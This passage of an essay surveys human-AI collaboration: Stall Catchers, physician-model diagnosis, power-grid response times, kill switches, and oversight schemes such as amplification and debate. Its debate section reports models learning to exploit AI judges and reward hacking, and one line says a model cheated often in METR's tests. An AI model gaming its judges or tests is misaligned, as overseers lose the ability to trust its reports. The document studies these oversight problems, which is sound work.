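The Alzheimer's project is much better documented. *Exploring CrowdBots* (Michelucci, Onac and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem behind the project. In mice bred to develop a form of Alzheimer's disease, blood stands still in about 2 per cent of the brain's capillaries, which reduces blood flow to the brain by about 30 per cent. Restoring the flow improves the mice's memory. To study the causes, researchers at Cornell had to watch short clips of individual vessels and label each one as flowing or stalled. Labelling the clips for a single research question took them six to twelve months.

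Michelucci's Human Computation Institute turned the labelling into an online game, Stall Catchers, launched in October 2016. In *Collective Solutions to Societal Problems* (2016), the institute promised to speed up the discovery of a treatment "by a factor of 30". By 2022 the game had cut the analysis for one research question to one or two months, and Michelucci reported a fivefold speed-up in *AI Readiness Supplement* (2022). That is a very useful gain, but it is a sixth of what the institute had promised, and it applies to one stage of the research rather than the whole search for a treatment.

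One reason for the shortfall may be that only 50 to 100 people played daily, out of more than 45,000 who had registered by 2022. The game also needs labels from about seven people for each vessel before the combined answer is reliable, so over 12 million individual labels produced about 1.5 million good enough for research.

The institute also tried to get everyone to play at once. Before the Megathon, an event in April 2019, BioSpace's *Alzheimer’s Research About to Reach Crushing Speeds* (2019), a press release, promised that thousands of people would analyse 67,000 vessels in an hour, work that would take a year in the laboratory. SciStarter's *Citizen scientists set new record for accelerating Alzheimer’s research* (2019) reports that they got through 76 per cent of the data over a weekend, which it counts as 2,566 hours, or 3.5 months, of laboratory work. Those two figures match only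 if the laboratory works day and night; at 40 hours a week, 2,566 hours is about 15 months. The event therefore missed its one-hour target by a wide margin, but participants did close to the promised amount of work.

The crowd's combined answers were accurate, with a sensitivity above 99 per cent and a specificity above 95 per cent, but stalled vessels are so rare that false alarms could still outnumber them. Of 1,000 vessels, about 20 are stalled, and the crowd would find nearly all of them. At a specificity of exactly 95 per cent, it would also flag 49 of the 980 flowing ones. An expert would then have to check about 69 vessels instead of 1,000, so it makes sense for amateurs to screen the vessels and for experts to check the ones they flag.

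The volunteers' answers produced real science, though it was less exciting than the publicity. *High fat diet worsens Alzheimer's disease-related behavioral abnormalities and neuropathology* (Bracko, Vinarcsik et al., 2020) used their scores for about 96,000 capillaries to test whether a fatty diet makes Alzheimer's worse by blocking more vessels. At least in mice, the diet did not seem to worsen the disease in this way. A negative result saves other researchers from following a false lead, and this one might have taken too long to be worth getting without the game.

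### Machines join the game

Machines also took over part of this project. The Human Computation Institute's *A Citizen Science project to fight Alzheimer‘s* (2016) announced a second game in which the public would trace the vessels before anyone labelled them, but in Bracko and colleagues' research, machine learning did the tracing.

Labelling was harder to automate. According to the Megathon's press release, only the human eye could do it accurately. The institute then gave the volunteers' labels to more than 900 entrants in a machine-learning competition, who produced 55 different models. None was good enough to replace the crowd. But individual volunteers are not good enough alone either, and the models' error patterns looked much like theirs, so the institute let some of the models play.

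The first bot, GAIA, joined a 24-hour event in April 2021. It labelled about two clips a minute without a break and came fourth. In October 2021 three bots worked through a whole dataset that people had already labelled. Mixed groups of people and bots reproduced the earlier human results at least as well as new groups of people did. This shows that bots can replace some of the volunteers without reducing quality, but not that mixed groups are better. Michelucci's 2022 slides include a further analysis that addresses this, in which groups containing the three bots were the best predictors of experts' labels. He later told Tran that people did better than the bots in *Stall Catchers*, and that the two together did better still.

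This is plausible evidence that people and machines complement each other, but it comes from the project's own director and uses models from 2021. A stronger model trained on the same labels might now do the job alone. The institute disputes this for its next project, on human brain tissue. Michelucci, Gusman and colleagues (2025) maintain in *Crowd‐powered histopathological analysis of brain samples from persons with Alzheimer disease* that the best automated methods still fall short of the quality researchers need for that work.

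That project, Beta Catchers, shows how merging can become the bottleneck. Volunteers mark Alzheimer's-related lesions on microscope images, and an algorithm groups the marks that seem to refer to the same lesion. In *Embedding human judgment in crowd aggregation*, Michelucci, Onac and colleagues (2025) found that the project needed 30 volunteers per image to match experts. They blame the algorithm, which compares only the distance between marks, not the image itself. It can therefore merge marks on two small lesions that are close together, or separate marks on opposite edges of one large lesion.

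They propose that the algorithm settle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person, who looks at the image and clicks "same" or "different". For one kind of lesion, the algorithm would merge any two marks within 15 pixels of each other and keep separate any two at least 80 pixels apart. This would settle 85.5 per cent of pairs, with an error rate of about 0.7 per cent. A person would judge the remaining pairs in about six seconds each, adding less than two minutes of work per image.

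The variance of an average of *m* independent contributions is proportional to 1/*m*. If bad merging causes two-thirds of the variance, removing it leaves a third, so 10 volunteers would give as steady a result as 30 did before. Total volunteer time would fall from 30 minutes per image to about 10.5. But the two-thirds figure is an assumption. At the time of writing, the team had only simulated the workload and had not yet tested whether 10 volunteers would match the experts.

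This is a neat use of human computation, but the human step may be temporary. Every click on "same" or "different" is an example that a machine could learn from to make the judgement itself, and the team says the human step could lead to its own replacement.

### Doctors and language models

Merging medical diagnoses is a better test of what a network could do than labelling a vessel, which has only two possible answers. There are thousands of possible diagnoses, and two doctors may word the same one differently. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform where physicians practise, along with 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians. Five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, were given the same cases, and each listed its five most probable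 diagnoses in order.

Software first matched every diagnosis to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" counted as the same answer. For each list that included it, a diagnosis then earned points equal to the contributor's weight divided by its position on the list, so second place earned half as much as first. The researchers set the weights using one-fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one, because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

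Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a model with a weight of 1.5 lists the clot first and heart failure second. The clot gets 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 points, pneumonia gets 1, and heart failure gets 0.75. The clot comes first on the combined list although the physician put it second.

The five models together did better than 85 per cent of the physicians, and adding even one physician to them improved the results. Replacing one physician in a group with one of the two best models also improved that group's results. Mixed groups of physicians and models outperformed groups of either kind alone, so they pass the stricter test of complementarity that Steyvers and colleagues set.

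The result is explained by physicians and models making different errors. The correct diagnosis was missing from a model's list in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician still named it 30 to 38 per cent of the time, and usually put it first. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49 per cent of cases, and the models' lists included it in 31 to 51 per cent of those.

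The physicians in this experiment never saw the models' answers, and nobody had to decide whom to trust. This may be why the experiment succeeded when so many others on human-AI teams failed. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), by contrast, physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and could change their own. They corrected between 35 and 47 per cent of their initial mistakes, but sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

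Zöller and colleagues' result has two limitations. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody has shown that the gain survives with the models of late 2026. The study also understates what people contribute. Each case was a written summary, so even the models tested alone relied on a doctor who had already examined the patient, ordered tests and decided which details to record.

### Trying out options

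Michelucci told Turk that the more faithful his enormous SimCity became, the better it would predict the outcome of a solution. Engineers call such a model a digital twin, a simulation of one particular thing that sensors keep up to date. Manufacturers use digital twins of individual jet engines to decide when each needs maintenance. In June 2024 the European Union's Destination Earth programme launched two digital twins of the planet's weather and climate, one for extreme weather and one for planning adaptation to climate change.

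Jet engines are about the easiest case for forecasting. Engineers know the physics, they have records from many engines of the same type, and a forecast doesn't change how an engine behaves. Floodwater also follows known physics and is unaffected by forecasts, but forecasters lack records of many similar floods. The people in the water's path meet none of these three conditions, and a public forecast is meant to change what they do.

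Suppose a flood will reach the homes of 1,000 people. Sandbags would protect 500 of them, and an evacuation would protect everyone who agreed to leave, so evacuation is the better plan if more than half will go. If 80 per cent leave, 200 people remain in danger, but if only 40 per cent leave, 600 do. Planners therefore need to know how many people will leave, even if they have a perfect forecast of the water.

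More data about people improves predictions about them less than one might expect. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for children and their parents in 4,242 American families, such as the children's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, collected over many years, and could use any method. Even the best predictions were poor, and only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables.

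Language models may improve predictions of how people behave. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a language model imitate them. The imitations matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as well as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later. This is impressive, but answering a survey is very different from deciding whether to leave home during a flood at night.

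The model in the flood example is still useful because it shows that the choice between the plans depends on one fact, whether the villagers would leave. People in the network can then ask the villagers whether they would, and what would stop them. If they are afraid of losing their cattle, a third plan that moves the cattle first could be better than either of the others.

### Why speed decides where people fit

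Some decisions must be made faster than a person can make them. If a fault doubles every *d* seconds and the response takes *t* seconds, the fault grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) before the response takes effect. A fault that doubles every 2 seconds grows 2⁵ = 32-fold if a person takes 10 seconds to respond, but by only about 4 per cent if a machine responds in a tenth of a second. Ten seconds is quick for a person, who has to notice an alarm, understand it, and choose the right control.

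The formula also gives the time available to respond. If a system can survive a fourfold increase, whoever responds has two doubling times to act, so a person who takes 10 seconds can handle a fault that doubles every 5 seconds or more slowly. If a flood doubles every six hours, an official who takes half an hour to decide lets it grow by only about 6 per cent. Institutions can be too slow even when individuals are fast enough. If an epidemic doubles every three days, a committee that takes a week to agree will face five times as many cases as when it started.

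Power grids have long had a division of labour based on response time. In continental Europe it looks roughly like this:

| Time | Who or what acts |
|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Automatic switches disconnect a faulty line or power station |
| Up to 30 seconds | Power stations and batteries automatically adjust their output to steady the grid |
| Up to about 5 minutes | Control software brings the grid back to its normal frequency |
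| Roughly 10 minutes to hours | Operators call up reserves, switch lines and change exports |
| Days to years ahead | People plan reserves, set the limits for the automatic switches and decide what to build |

Machines do the fast work within limits people set beforehand. An automated laboratory can use a similar arrangement, with less time pressure. A robot arm has to stop at once if it hits something, but the choice of the next experiment can usually wait until a scientist is available.

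The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows what this arrangement can and can't do. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reconstructed the events in a report that October. Shortly after noon, the grid's power flows began to swing. Operators had minutes to respond, and they calmed the swings by switching in more lines and reducing exports to France. These measures also raised the voltage. At 12:32:57 a first group of power plants disconnected, and others followed as the voltage climbed. Twenty-seven seconds later, the grid had collapsed across both countries.

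Nobody could have diagnosed and stopped such a cascade in 27 seconds. The automatic defences acted in time, but they could not stop it either. They followed a plan that people had made for a shortage of power, and their main measure was to cut off customers. This helps in a shortage, but it also tends to raise the voltage, and high voltage was the original problem.

People became useful again once the collapse was over. Operators restarted the grid region by region, using hydroelectric plants and the connections to France and Morocco, and had restored Spain's transmission network by about 4 a.m. the next day. So in the fastest parts of a network, people contribute mainly by preparing beforehand and repairing damage afterwards. A better simulation could help them prepare by showing them failures they have not thought of.

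### Measuring the result

In the last step, the sensors measure what the action achieved. A grid is well suited to this because instruments all over it record the voltage many times a second. Even so, the investigators took five months to publish an account of those 27 seconds.

After the flood, the gauges would show how high the water rose, and someone would have to find out how many people had left. The network could compare both numbers with its forecast and correct the model. It could not observe what would have happened if the village had used sandbags instead. Over many floods and villages, it could try different warnings and learn which ones people follow. Climate policies and border settlements offer far fewer comparable trials, and their results may take decades to appear. The network would therefore learn most slowly about the wicked problems that Michelucci and Dickinson proposed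 it for.

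## Who sets the goals and checks the results

For people to direct a hybrid network, someone has to decide what it is for, notice when it goes wrong, and be able to stop it. Michelucci told Turk that people should keep control of the overall goals, and that his motto was "always build in a kill switch". Turk pointed out that the drawback is having to trust people, rather than machines, with power.

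Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021), who study how people work with machines, similarly hold in *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* that a person must be the ultimate decision maker, whether a system follows fixed rules or adapts by itself. For example, when an airliner's autopilot meets a situation its designers did not plan for, the pilots have to take over at once. This works because the pilots know how to fly and everyone on board wants to land safely. In a network of a million people, few members could take over, and they may not agree on what goal to pursue.

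### Goals and the kill switch

In the flood example, the villagers want dry houses, the farmers downstream want dry fields, and the company that runs the dam wants enough water behind it to generate electricity. Software can forecast how each plan would affect each group, but it can't settle whose losses matter most.

A vote may not settle it either. Suppose three villages of equal size have to choose between raising the levee, widening the river, and moving the houses:

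| Village | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Levee | Widening | Moving |
| East | Widening | Moving | Levee |
| South | Moving | Levee | Widening |

Two villages out of three prefer the levee to widening, two prefer widening to moving, and two prefer moving to the levee. If the villages vote on two of the plans and then vote between the winner and the third plan, the third plan always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses the result. Condorcet, whose theorem supports majority voting on questions of fact, also discovered this problem with voting on preferences.

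Software can help people look for a plan that more of them would accept. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports on a November 2025 talk in which Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, recommended Polis, a tool that Taiwan's government has used. Polis shows people which cluster of opinion their posts belong to and where seemingly opposed clusters agree. The network still needs a rule for cases where the clusters disagree.

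The kill switch also needs a rule about who may use it. Suppose five people share it. Each has a 5 per cent chance in any year of wanting to stop a network that is working well, and a 20 per cent chance of missing a real emergency. If their errors are independent, the rule makes a large difference:

| Who can stop the network | Chance of a needless stop in a year | Chance of missing an emergency |
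|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 23% | 0.03% |
| Any three together | 0.1% | 6% |
| Only all five together | Almost none | 67% |

Requiring three people looks like the best compromise, but five people who watch the same screen will probably miss the same emergency.

Stopping the network can be dangerous too. If it is directing an evacuation, switching it off leaves the bus drivers without routes. People will be afraid to switch it off unless the designers have decided beforehand what happens next and some people have stayed in practice at doing the work without the machines.

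### Splitting a question into parts people can judge

A switch is useful only if someone can tell that the network has gone wrong. This is hard when the network produces something no person could have produced, such as a detailed evacuation plan for 100 villages. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes amplification, a way of extending human judgement to train AI on tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly.

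*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the basic step. A person answers a question with help from a model, and developers then train the model to imitate the result. For the evacuation plan, it could work like this:

1. Developers start with a model that can answer simple questions, such as whether a particular road will be under water at noon.
2. A person has to judge whether one village's plan is safe. She splits this into ten simple questions, puts them to the model, and combines its answers.
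3. Developers train the model on many such judgements until it can judge a village's plan by itself.
4. The person moves on to a district of ten villages. She asks the improved model about each village and combines the answers, and developers train the model on those judgements as well.
5. She does the same for a region of ten districts.

The judgement about the region now depends on 1,000 simple questions, but the person never had to handle more than ten at a time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that this might keep a stronger model in line with human wishes because everything it learns comes from human supervision.

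Small errors can add up, though. If the plan is safe only when all 1,000 answers are right, and each is right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that they are all right is about 0.004 per cent. Even if each is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance is only about 37 per cent. Asking three models each question and taking the majority answer would help if their errors were independent, but AI models tend to make the same errors.

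There is little evidence on whether amplification works outside the laboratory. Christiano and colleagues tested it on algorithmic problems, which have exact answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed it among methods that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. The closest practical test is probably OpenAI's 2021 work on summarising books. A model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, so people could check each step without reading the whole book. Its summaries were as good as human ones for only about 5 per cent of books.

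The main objection to amplification is that some questions cannot be split into smaller ones. Nobody can judge whether a novel is moving by grading its chapters one at a time. Evacuation routes also depend on one another. Each village's route may be safe by itself, even though all 100 routes use the same bridge. The person could add a question about shared bridges, but only if she thought of it. Shi and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that it is still an open question which tasks can be usefully split. The objection is especially serious for wicked problems, which have no fixed list of parts.

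*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers another approach for tasks that are hard to split. Each specialist judges the whole case but only rules out answers within her own field. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can rule out heart failure.

Such partial judgements can even measure a machine's accuracy. Suppose each case has ten possible diagnoses and specialists rule out one of the nine wrong ones at random. When the machine is wrong, the specialists have a one-in-nine chance of ruling out its answer. If this happens in 3 per cent of cases, the machine's error rate must be about 9 × 3 = 27 per cent. The method requires a list of possible answers, which is often available in medicine but not in climate negotiations.

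### Debate before a human judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. If one model defends the evacuation plan, the other only has to find one flaw, such as the shared bridge, and the judge only has to check that bridge. The judge no longer needs to think of the right question because the opposing model has an incentive to raise it.

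Debate relies on the truth being easier to argue for than a falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives this some support. It found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. But their arguments against their own beliefs scored higher for clarity and relevance, so a judge who rewards good presentation could be misled. When the models took turns, the second speaker also had a significant advantage.

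*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges. The 507 participants were not experts in the ten scientific and technological topics used, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, then chose again after reading a debate or taking part in one of the other set-ups. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated, with three turns each of up to 100 words.

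Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Other participants instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for an answer that might be right or wrong. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but accuracy reached only 57.6 per cent. With about 90 people in the debate group, that is not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When Carro and colleagues combined judges into small groups, a vote weighted by each judge's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting judges discuss the debate did not help, which fits the earlier evidence that people should judge independently before a network merges their answers.

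Judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges. A network could accept these judges' decisions and send the rest for more checking, but only 28 per cent of decisions reached that level of confidence.

A single adviser may do badly because nobody exposes what it leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. This is a serious problem for a network in which people mostly approve a single machine's proposals.

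People could not judge every decision in a large network, so weaker AI models would probably have to judge some debates. In tests of AI judges by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When copies of one model discussed a debate, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than an incorrect minority did. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, but it was clear only with seven judges.

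*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for some of the mixed results. One model answered a programming or logic problem, a second copy of it criticised or endorsed the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising right answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate.

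The experiment tested only five pairings of AI models, too few to establish a general rule, and had no human judges. Still, the explanation fits older findings. *Human-AI Complementarity* notes that debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but did little when the judge had the same information. Debate therefore seems useful when it gives the judge new information that she can check, such as the location of a bridge.

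Human judges are also biased. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged more accurately when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, but no kind of reasoning protected them from the biases tested. The sample for each kind of reasoning was small. A model trained to win debates could learn to exploit such biases. Carro and colleagues cite research in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the AI judge. They describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate training can make a model less likely to earn high scores by cheating.

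### Institutional alignment

Amplification and debate check one answer at a time. A network with millions of members would also need lasting rules about who may do what. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls its approach to this "institutional alignment". It compares training AI with human feedback, the usual method, to a parent correcting a child, and argues that this cannot work for billions of AI agents. Human societies rely on courts, markets and bureaucracies, in which people fill defined roles, rather than on everyone being virtuous.

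Evans and colleagues want people and AI agents to have defined roles like those of the judge, attorneys and jury in a courtroom, which can function whoever fills them. They also want AI systems to audit one another. A labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and an AI in the judicial branch might check whether the executive branch's risk assessments are constitutional. Evans and colleagues doubt that business graduates with spreadsheets could catch trading systems that use AI to collude.

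Evans and colleagues argue persuasively that nobody should regulate themselves. But besides roles, courts depend on the power to summon witnesses and jail people who refuse to obey, and on higher courts that can overturn their decisions. Evans and colleagues do not explain who would appoint the auditing systems, what would happen when an auditor and the audited company disagreed, or who could force the company to comply. They write that "humans remain in the loop" without specifying which roles people must keep.

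They also treat a role as more important than who or what fills it. This is risky when one model could fill several roles, such as judge and attorney, because copies that make the same mistakes can't catch them. Suppose two auditors each miss 10 per cent of violations. If their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of violations would get past both, but nearly 10 per cent might if the auditors are copies of the same model.

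Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), which Evans and colleagues cite for the idea, supplies some of the missing detail. Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In the ones that lasted, most people affected by the rules could help change them, penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and there were cheap ways to settle disputes. A flood network could adopt all three practices, but it is less clear whether they would work among strangers, or what would count as a small penalty for software.

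### Organisations with goals of their own

Weyl claims that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to the Harvard Gazette, he counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples because they can do things that people cannot do alone. He thinks AI becomes dangerous when designers separate it from people, because it then lacks the feedback that would keep it stable.

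These organisations count as superintelligences only by a low standard, which is that they can do more than one person can. The comparison is still useful because large organisations are the best available evidence of how networks of people and machines behave.

The computer scientist Danny Hillis draws a less comfortable lesson from the same examples. In his essay "The First Machine Intelligences", in *Possible Minds* (2019), he describes corporations and nation-states as hybrid superintelligences whose goals differ from those of their members. Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, adds that founders, shareholders, employees and customers can all influence a corporation without any of them controlling it. For example, Facebook helped conspiracy theorists find each other, but he thinks this resulted from how the company made money rather than from a decision by anyone there.

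Hillis also explains how people can lose influence inside an organisation. An employee could once ignore a senseless or unkind company policy. Once the company builds the policy into its software, she may be unable to help a customer even if she wants to. The organisation employs as many people as before, but their judgement affects less of what it does.

Hillis cites Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, to explain why individuals cannot control such organisations. As he states it, a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls. This proves less than he suggests, because people rarely need to control every detail. Suppose 100 different events could push a company off course and each needs its own response. An owner with only ten responses cannot keep the company on one exact path, but she may be able to limit it to ten outcomes, none of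 them disastrous. A kill switch has only two positions, so it can end a harmful activity but cannot steer the network towards a better one.

In the discussion after Hillis's talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik objected that people became healthier and had fewer accidents while corporations and modern states grew. She saw no principle that would make corporate goals conflict with human ones. Hillis replied that it depends on the balance of power, and that technology had recently done more to help large corporations than to help individuals influence them.

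Gopnik is right that large organisations can serve people well, but they often needed elections, trade unions, courts and a free press to make them do so. Being made up of people was not enough, since slave-trading companies were too. A hybrid network could therefore pursue goals that most of its members would reject, even if every step depended on human work. Michelucci warned in his chapter of a related danger, "collective psychopathology", a breakdown in how a group processes information that resembles mental illness in a person.

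### Misuse

The people in charge of a network can also intend it to do harm. Michelucci and Dickinson warned in their *Science* article about "disinformation engineering", in which someone designs a human computation system to cause panic, steal information or manipulate behaviour.

The idea came from a 2014 workshop whose organisers gave one group permission to "do evil". Michelucci and colleagues describe the group's plan in their roadmap. The attacker first builds a social network of gullible people, troublemakers and automated accounts. The attacker then plants a false story, watches how it spreads, and adjusts the campaign to get the desired effect. Meanwhile, the troublemakers and automated accounts work against anyone who tries to correct the story. This is the same cycle of acting, measuring and correcting that would make a flood network useful.

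Microtasks make misuse harder to notice. Suppose a website pays 1,000 people to say which of two messages would make them leave home faster. The answers could improve flood warnings or help someone start a panic, and the workers could not tell which. Michelucci's kill switch offers no protection if the attacker controls it. Contributors would need to know who is running a project and what it is for, and have somewhere to report suspicions.

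### Pay and credit

People who do microtasks usually have no say in a network's goals. Michelucci describes online marketplaces where a "requester" posts small jobs and often pays only for work that meets a minimum standard. These marketplaces mainly protected requesters, so workers came to rely on TurkOpticon, a website where they could rate requesters and warn each other about bad ones.

In a 2018 paper, Kotaro Hara and colleagues reported that 2,676 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known marketplace, had median earnings of about $2 an hour. Only 4 per cent earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Unpaid time partly explains the low pay. A 30-second task that pays 5 cents seems to offer $6 an hour. If the worker also spends 30 seconds finding each task, she earns $3 an hour, and if requesters then reject a tenth of her work, she earns $2.70.

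Some of the work was also distressing. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned between about $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI train software to detect such material. These figures are several years old, and AI companies now also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers, who can earn far more. But their pay is weak evidence of conditions for people who do simpler tasks.

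Michelucci expected automation to leave people with a narrower but more satisfying set of jobs, and thought they could be content even when they took instructions from software. The roadmap he wrote with colleagues was more cautious, and listed fair labour practices, differences in power and dignified participation as questions for research.

Volunteers may care more about credit than pay. In the Stardust@home project, the public searched microscope images for interstellar dust, and according to Michelucci, all 30,000 participants became co-authors of the resulting article in *Science*. Users of reCAPTCHA, by contrast, received neither pay nor credit, and many did not know they were transcribing anything.

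Sharing credit becomes harder when people build on each other's work. Michelucci imagines a study in which one person supplies the hypothesis, another designs the method, a third improves it and a fourth does the statistics. The obvious rule of crediting each person with what the project would lose without her can fail badly. Suppose a flood warning is worth $100 and needs a planner and at least one of two people who read the same river gauge. The planner gets credit for the full $100 because the warning is worth nothing without her. Each reader gets nothing because the other could still read the gauge, even though the warning would be impossible if both were missing.

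The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a fairer method in 1953. Each person gets credit for the average value she adds when she joins, taken across every order in which the three could join. The planner completes the warning in four of the six orders and each reader in one, so the planner gets about $67 and each reader about $17. The method becomes laborious in large groups, since ten people can join in more than 3.6 million orders. It also requires an estimate of what every smaller group would have achieved, which is easy for a river gauge and very hard for a scientific discovery.

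## Human researchers and AI improving AI together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta propose that human researchers and AI systems work together on building better AI, with each making the other better at research. They start with this one problem and a much smaller group than the crowds Michelucci and Dickinson wanted to work on the world's hardest problems. Weston and Foerster call their approach co-improvement. Its goal is co-superintelligence, in which both people and AI exceed present human abilities.

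### Co-improvement and self-improvement

The alternative to this collaboration is self-improvement, in which people build the first system and it then improves itself without them. Systems can do this to different degrees. Any neural network adjusts its own weights, the numbers it learns during training, to fit data that people have chosen. Newer systems also write their own practice problems and grade their own answers, and both techniques are now routine. As of December 2025, systems that redesign themselves or rewrite their own code were still at an early stage, and recursive self-improvement, in which each system designs a more capable successor, was theoretical.

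Co-improvement would keep people involved at every stage. People and AI would choose problems, build benchmarks, invent methods, run experiments and analyse errors together. They would also work together on safety, computing infrastructure, practical uses and scientific writing. In one part of the proposal, many people would work on a problem while AI collects their views, structures the debate and looks for consensus. This part most resembles Michelucci's network.

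Weston and Foerster acknowledge that researchers already use AI for coding and writing. They see this help as a by-product of general progress and expect it to get much better if developers measure and train research collaboration skills directly, as they did with coding.

Proponents of co-improvement claim that it would be faster than self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human researchers. Major advances in AI have usually combined new data with a new method, as when the ImageNet photographs and the neural network AlexNet together transformed image recognition. Researchers found each combination only after many dead ends. AI could shorten the search for the next one, but it is not yet good enough to search alone.

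This was plausible in 2025, but Weston and Foerster report no experiments, and the comparison they need is difficult. If skills improve when developers target them, putting the same effort into training AI to do research by itself should improve that skill too.

Co-improvement may be safer because people who take part in each step can notice when the research is becoming harmful and redirect it. A system working alone might pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving" AI without considering what people need.

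Weston and Foerster add that AI could help fix its own faults. In their view, jailbreaks (requests that trick a model into breaking its rules) succeed because the model is not capable enough to recognise the trick. This may be true, but more capable models can also be better at cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated often in METR's tests, was one of the most capable models of its time.

### What "necessary" could mean

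Weston and Foerster concede that AI will in the long run surpass people "in all task metrics, and by a large margin". They expect successful co-improvement to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself. Yet they want people to remain "always a necessary, but maximally augmented, part" of scientific, economic and all other decisions.

People's contribution to research would probably shrink as AI improved, like the weaker forecaster's in the river example, so it is hard to see how leaving them out would continue to make results worse. People would then be necessary only because of their standing, not their ability. Weston and Foerster offer this collaboration as a vision for AI researchers to adopt, but do not explain what would keep people in the process once leaving them out produced better results.

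People could reach co-superintelligence even if AI didn't need them. Today's chess professionals prepare with engines and understand the game better than earlier generations did, but this doesn't improve the engines. AI might likewise teach scientists to understand far more than anyone does now while making all the discoveries itself. That would be co-superintelligence but not hybrid superintelligence.

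If Weston and Foerster are right about where AI is heading, the safety argument depends on what people achieve while they are still useful. The values and safeguards people help build would have to keep working in a system that no longer needed human help.

### A test of human direction

In October 2026 Weston and a larger group published their first tests of these ideas. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) examined how much human direction helps an AI agent create a benchmark. This was a good task because it requires deciding what is worth measuring, and METR's staff had found AI-designed evaluations useless.

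Their framework, AutoBenchmark, works as follows:

1. An agent, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, decides what to measure and writes ten tasks with marking criteria and reference solutions.
2. Muse Spark itself and a weaker model, Muse Glimmer, try to solve the tasks. Low scores mean a harder benchmark.
3. Muse Spark also acts as a panel of judges. They check whether the benchmark measures what it claims to, whether it is correct, solvable and useful, and whether it is acceptable overall.
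4. The agent reads the scores and criticisms, then revises the hardest version that has passed every check. The whole process runs for ten rounds.

The judges check that tasks are feasible, because an agent optimizing only for low scores could set impossible ones. In one run, the fifth version was the hardest so far, with a score of 47.4, but the judges decided it was not feasible. The agent returned to its third version and reached 43.5 in the eighth round. Judges can also catch faults that make a benchmark too easy. In one case, they noticed that supposedly neutral files gave away the answers.

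People gave the agent no direction, one sentence about what to test, or a detailed specification with hand-picked source material. The table shows the scores for Rebuttal Bench, which tests whether AI can tell if a scientist's reply resolves a peer reviewer's objection. The undirected agent chose its own subject.

| Model attempting the tasks | No direction | One sentence | Detailed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
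| Muse Spark | 90 | 84.4 | 43.5 |
| Muse Glimmer | 84 | 83.7 | 51.2 |
| Nemotron | 80 | 81 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 83.1 | 65.9 |

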